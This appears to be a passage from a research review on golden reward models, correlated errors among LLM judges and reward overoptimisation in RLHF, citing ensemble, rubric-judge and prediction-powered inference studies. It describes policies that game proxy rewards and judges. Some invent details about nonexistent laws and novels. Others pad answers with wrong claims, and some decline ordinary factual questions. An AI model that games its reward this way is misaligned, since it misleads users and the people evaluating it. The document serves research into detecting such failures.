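Work on ensembles had already suggested that reward models with the same pretraining make similar mistakes. The members of an ensemble should disagree where they are likely to be wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained one model, in effect a golden reward model, on all the available human comparisons of summaries and used it to label data for an ensemble. They then measured how far each prediction was from the golden model's probabilities. Disagreement within the ensemble had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with this error. The members had different final layers and training samples but started from the same pretrained model, and Gleave and Irving suspected that this made them too similar.

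Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models that share pretraining also share errors. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one model picked the best of n responses, models with the same pretraining seed rated its picks higher than models with a different seed did. Larger models showed the same gap. On two of the tasks, reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

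Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries, with the largest models, the win rate over the initial policy was 90.0% for the first kind of ensemble, 87.3% for the second and 85.3% for a single reward model. But all the members of an ensemble still shared some faults. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy on an ensemble, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the labellers' preferences don't explain the increase.

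The most direct evidence about golden models comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who scored these policies with two evaluators. Their main evaluator was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. As a check, they also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on this data, to judge which responses were better. The PaLM 2 comparisons showed more overoptimisation, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. They conclude that an evaluator trained on the proxies' preference data can overestimate a policy's quality. PaLM 2 also differed from the T5 model in size, pretraining and method of judging, so the shared preference data may not be the only cause.

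### Two golden models and a test of kinship

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the average of two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1, as its golden reward, and checked it with judges from two other model families. The two Skywork models' scores had a correlation of 0.925, and the models agreed on 91.4% of 444 test pairs. Two Gemma 4 judges agreed with the golden reward on 85.4% and 86.4% of those pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with it on 87.0% of the pairs for which it gave the same answer in both orders of the responses.

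A correlation of 0.925 limits how much independent error each golden model has, but not how much error they share. Under the model above, two golden models with no shared error that agree with people on 91% of random pairs would have this correlation, but so would two with a shared error of 0.5 that agree with people on only 79%. These two models could plausibly share errors because they come from one developer's series. The agreement with Gemma and Claude is better evidence, but none of these scores comes from a person.

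Wang and colleagues tested whether a policy can more easily exploit a reward model from its own family. They trained policies and proxies from Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, using models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The proxies learned from a common pool of pairs labelled with the averaged golden reward. Since Qwen proxies were more accurate with the same amount of data, they also trained some Qwen proxies on only 3,000 pairs to match the accuracy of Llama and OLMo proxies trained on 20,000. They put all rewards on a common scale and defined "rent" as the proxy reward minus the golden reward.

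Proxies gave responses from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more of this false reward than proxies from other families did. Nearly all of the difference was there before any optimisation, and selecting the best of up to 256 responses barely changed it. To see whether optimisation made things worse, the researchers measured the share of the proxy's gain that was false:

false share = 1 − (golden gain / proxy gain)

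Under best-of-64, the false share differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between same-family and cross-family pairings, and by 0.6 points with matched proxies. The amount of training data mattered far more. The share averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama policies on Qwen and Llama proxies, with three runs for each combination. At a divergence of 4 nats, the false share was 0.2 percentage points higher for same-family pairings, but the 95% interval ran from −10.0 to +10.1, so an effect of several points in either direction remains possible.

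A constant premium affects comparisons of absolute scores between policies from different families. It has little effect on the NDR, because a premium that applies equally before and after training cancels out.

These results concern policies and proxies from the same model family, and the study has only a few checks on golden models and proxies from the same family. Each proxy's correlation with the Qwen-based golden model was within 0.03 of its correlation with the Llama-based one, so a proxy did not agree much more with the golden model from its own family. The Qwen-based golden model scored Qwen responses about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama-based one did, while the Llama-based model had no similar bias toward Llama responses. The favouritism result also held when either golden model was used alone.

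These checks suggest that, in this set-up, sharing a family with the golden model has little effect beyond what the proxy learns from the labels. But every proxy was trained to imitate the average of the two golden models, which made it less likely to match either one especially closely. The checks also cannot detect errors that both golden models share. A stronger test would train each proxy on labels from only one golden model, then have both golden models and people score the finished policies. It would check whether the golden model from the proxy's family overrates the policies, relative to people's scores, by more than the other golden model does.

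The study shows two equally accurate proxies with different faults, which the golden models did not fully share. The Qwen and Llama proxies used in reinforcement learning both had an accuracy of 79.8% against the golden reward. Wang and colleagues asked the trained policies about laws, novels and companies that do not exist. Policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 17% to 30% for those trained on the Llama proxy. But the Llama-trained policies also left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. A golden model can expose a fault such as inventing details only if it does not share that fault. Before the reinforcement learning, the golden models had scored invented details about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations below honest uncertainty, while the Qwen proxy had scored them higher.

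### Panels of models from different families

Averaging several golden models reduces the errors they make independently but leaves the ones they share. The table extends the earlier calculation to these averages, for a proxy whose accuracy against people is 77.3% throughout.

| Reference | Accuracy if all models share an error of 0.5 | Accuracy if no error is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One golden model | 82.8% | 69.4% |
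| Average of three | 85.7% | 73.6% |
| Average of very many | 87.7% | 77.3% |

If the golden models' errors are independent, a larger panel brings the simulated accuracy closer to the truth. If the golden models share an error with the proxy, a larger panel moves the simulated accuracy further from the truth, because it reduces the individual errors that had been hiding part of the shared error's effect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for ensembles used in training. As the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is best under the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

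*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much independent information a real panel contains. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, their number of effective votes is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average correlation among nine judges was 0.391, which gives 9/4.13, or 2.18, effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. Some of those items may have been hard, but in half of them the judges saw a contradiction where the reference label had none, even though contradictions made up only 16.5% of the labels.

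A second judge from the same family, such as the one Raychev and colleagues used, is a weak check. Judges from different developers should help, up to a point. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This happened more often when the models had the same developer or architecture, but also when both were accurate. The strongest available golden model may therefore share more errors with a strong proxy than a weaker golden model would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of automated judge from different vendors. The language model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised "decision model". The study could not determine how much of this came from shared training, unstated grading conventions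 or disagreement among the human raters.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what a panel from three model families can and cannot detect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. A judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-4o-mini served as a weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which used the same rubrics but played no part in training.

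Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

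With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, were consistent with the panel's reward. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other policy kept most of its improvement to the end. The panel had therefore exposed real errors in the training judge's grading. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. For example, both gave credit for two-part criteria when the answer met only one part.

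Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the policy trained using the strong medical judge. The panel of three judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only about 9% was for avoiding a fault. A policy could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them wrong.

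The panel could not detect this fault while it used the rubrics, because the training judge and all three panel members applied the same ones. In the notation above, the rubric is part of s for every judge, regardless of family.

The reversal doesn't show that people would prefer the original model. In the comparison without rubrics, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one. That contrast closely matches the difference between the two models. The reversal shows that the verdict depends heavily on the instructions. Choosing between the two sets of instructions requires human readers, and the researchers did not ask any to compare these answers.

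Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and scientific experts on separate answers, using macro-F1, which averages performance on passed and failed criteria and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. By this measure, the panel was hardly closer to the experts than the judge it was checking. Yet on the training questions, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. This contrast is a reason not to treat a unanimous panel as ground truth. It does not prove shared error, because the two figures use different measures and different answers, and experts disagree among themselves, but Mahmoud and colleagues say they cannot rule it out.

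### Correcting the reference with a small human sample

Human labels can correct a simulated result even when there are far too few of them to replace it. The method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data such as protein measurements and satellite images. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people would prefer a new policy's answer to the old policy's. The golden model gives its verdict f on N prompts without human labels, where f is 1 if it prefers the new answer and 0 if it doesn't. On another n prompts, there is also a human verdict Y. The estimate is

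(1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)]

The first term is the golden model's win rate on the large set. The second corrects for the model's average error on the small set. Suppose the golden model prefers the new policy on 70% of 10,000 prompts. On 400 other prompts, the golden model prefers the new policy 69% of the time, while people prefer it 60% of the time. The corrected win rate is 70% + (60% − 69%) = 61%.

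Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid whatever the quality of the predictions, even if the golden model is biased and shares all its errors with the proxy. A poor golden model only makes the intervals wider. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to evaluating AI models with a mixture of human and AI labels.

It helps more when the golden model predicts individual human verdicts more accurately. The basic method can be worse than using the human labels alone, but *PPI++* (2023) corrects this by giving inaccurate predictions less weight. The table applies both versions to the example and shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a golden model.

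| Golden model agrees with people on | Human labels collected | Worth, basic method | Worth, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of prompts | 400 | 384 | 507 |
| 90% of prompts | 400 | 957 | 1,035 |

When golden and human verdicts agree 75% of the time, which is in the usual range for human preferences, 10,000 golden verdicts add only about as much information as another hundred human labels. Even unlimited golden verdicts multiply the value of each human label by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between golden and human verdicts, so doubling that value requires a correlation of 0.71.

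Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, found a more general limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A developer testing one of the strongest available policies may have no better model to use as the judge, so this limit applies where human labels are hardest to replace. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) presents a method that adjusts its reliance on the automatic judge as it gathers evidence about it, and returns to conventional testing on human data if the judge is too inaccurate.

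A modest sample of human labels can reveal shared error. In the first row of the opening table, the proxy's accuracy is 82.8% when measured against the golden model, but its true accuracy is 77.3%. A researcher could have people label some of the same pairs, then compare the proxy's agreement with those labels to its agreement with the golden model. With about 300 pairs, the 5.5-point difference would be twice its standard error, provided that the labels reflect h without noise.

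The correction only works if the labelled prompts and responses come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. Human labels on the initial policy's answers cannot correct the golden model's scores for an optimised policy, so each policy needs its own labels. A rotation with ten policies, at 400 labels each, would need 4,000 labels. The method also cannot fully correct the NDR. It can correct the measured gain of the proxy-trained policy, but the comparison policy was still trained on the golden model, and correcting its score will not show what training on human preferences would have produced.

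### Predicting human gains from repeated ratings

Correcting a policy's score requires the policy to exist. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, instead estimate the human gain before anyone optimises anything. They start with a set of responses, each of which has a proxy score and at least two human ratings. To imitate optimisation, they give each response a weight proportional to exp(t × proxy score) and gradually increase t, so that high-scoring responses count for more. If K is the KL divergence between the new weights and the original equal ones, the average human rating rises by approximately

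A·√K + B·K

This has the same form as the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues, but Choi and colleagues derive it mathematically for small K and calculate the coefficients from the ratings. With z for the standardised proxy score and j for the human rating minus its average,

A = √2 · average(j·z)

B = average(j·z²) − ⅔ · average(j·z) · average(z³)

A measures how well the proxy and the human ratings agree overall. B shows whether the gain starts to level off or speed up. If the proxy scores and ratings are both normally distributed, B is zero and the gain is √(2K) times their correlation, in standard deviations of the human rating. If the highest proxy scores go partly to padded answers that people dislike, average(j·z²) falls and B can become negative. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore have different gain curves.

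To test the predictions, Choi and colleagues calculated A and B from 30% of the responses in several datasets and predicted the gain on the other 70%. The table gives the average error at K = 0.10 as a percentage of the actual gain.

| Responses and proxy | Error using A and B | Error using A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one human rater as proxy | 8% | 14% |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | 17% | 24% |
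| Translations, one human rater as proxy | 10% | 15% |
| Stories, one human rater as proxy | 4% | 5% |

In most of these tests the proxy was a person whose ratings the researchers compared with those of the other raters. That is an easier case than a reward model, which may have biases that no rater has. But B also reduced the error by 27% compared with A alone when the proxy was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Ordinary curve-fitting methods did about as well as the formula, so the formula's main advantage is that its coefficients are easy to interpret.

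The predictions cover only very weak optimisation. The researchers checked them mainly up to a divergence of 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 already reaches about 0.19. The falls in golden reward that Gao and colleagues studied occur at several nats, and a negative B does not mean that such a fall will happen. In a small test with actual DPO training, the gain, as scored by another reward model rather than by people, was only about half of what ideal reweighting would have produced at the same divergence.

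Within its range, a researcher could still use the method to check a golden model by calculating A and B for a proxy twice on the same responses, once with human ratings as the reference and once with golden scores on the same scale. If the two predicted curves differ at 0.10 nats, the golden model is a poor guide to how people would respond to even slight optimisation of that proxy. If they match, the golden model has passed a test on ordinary responses, but its reliability at 6 nats is still unknown.
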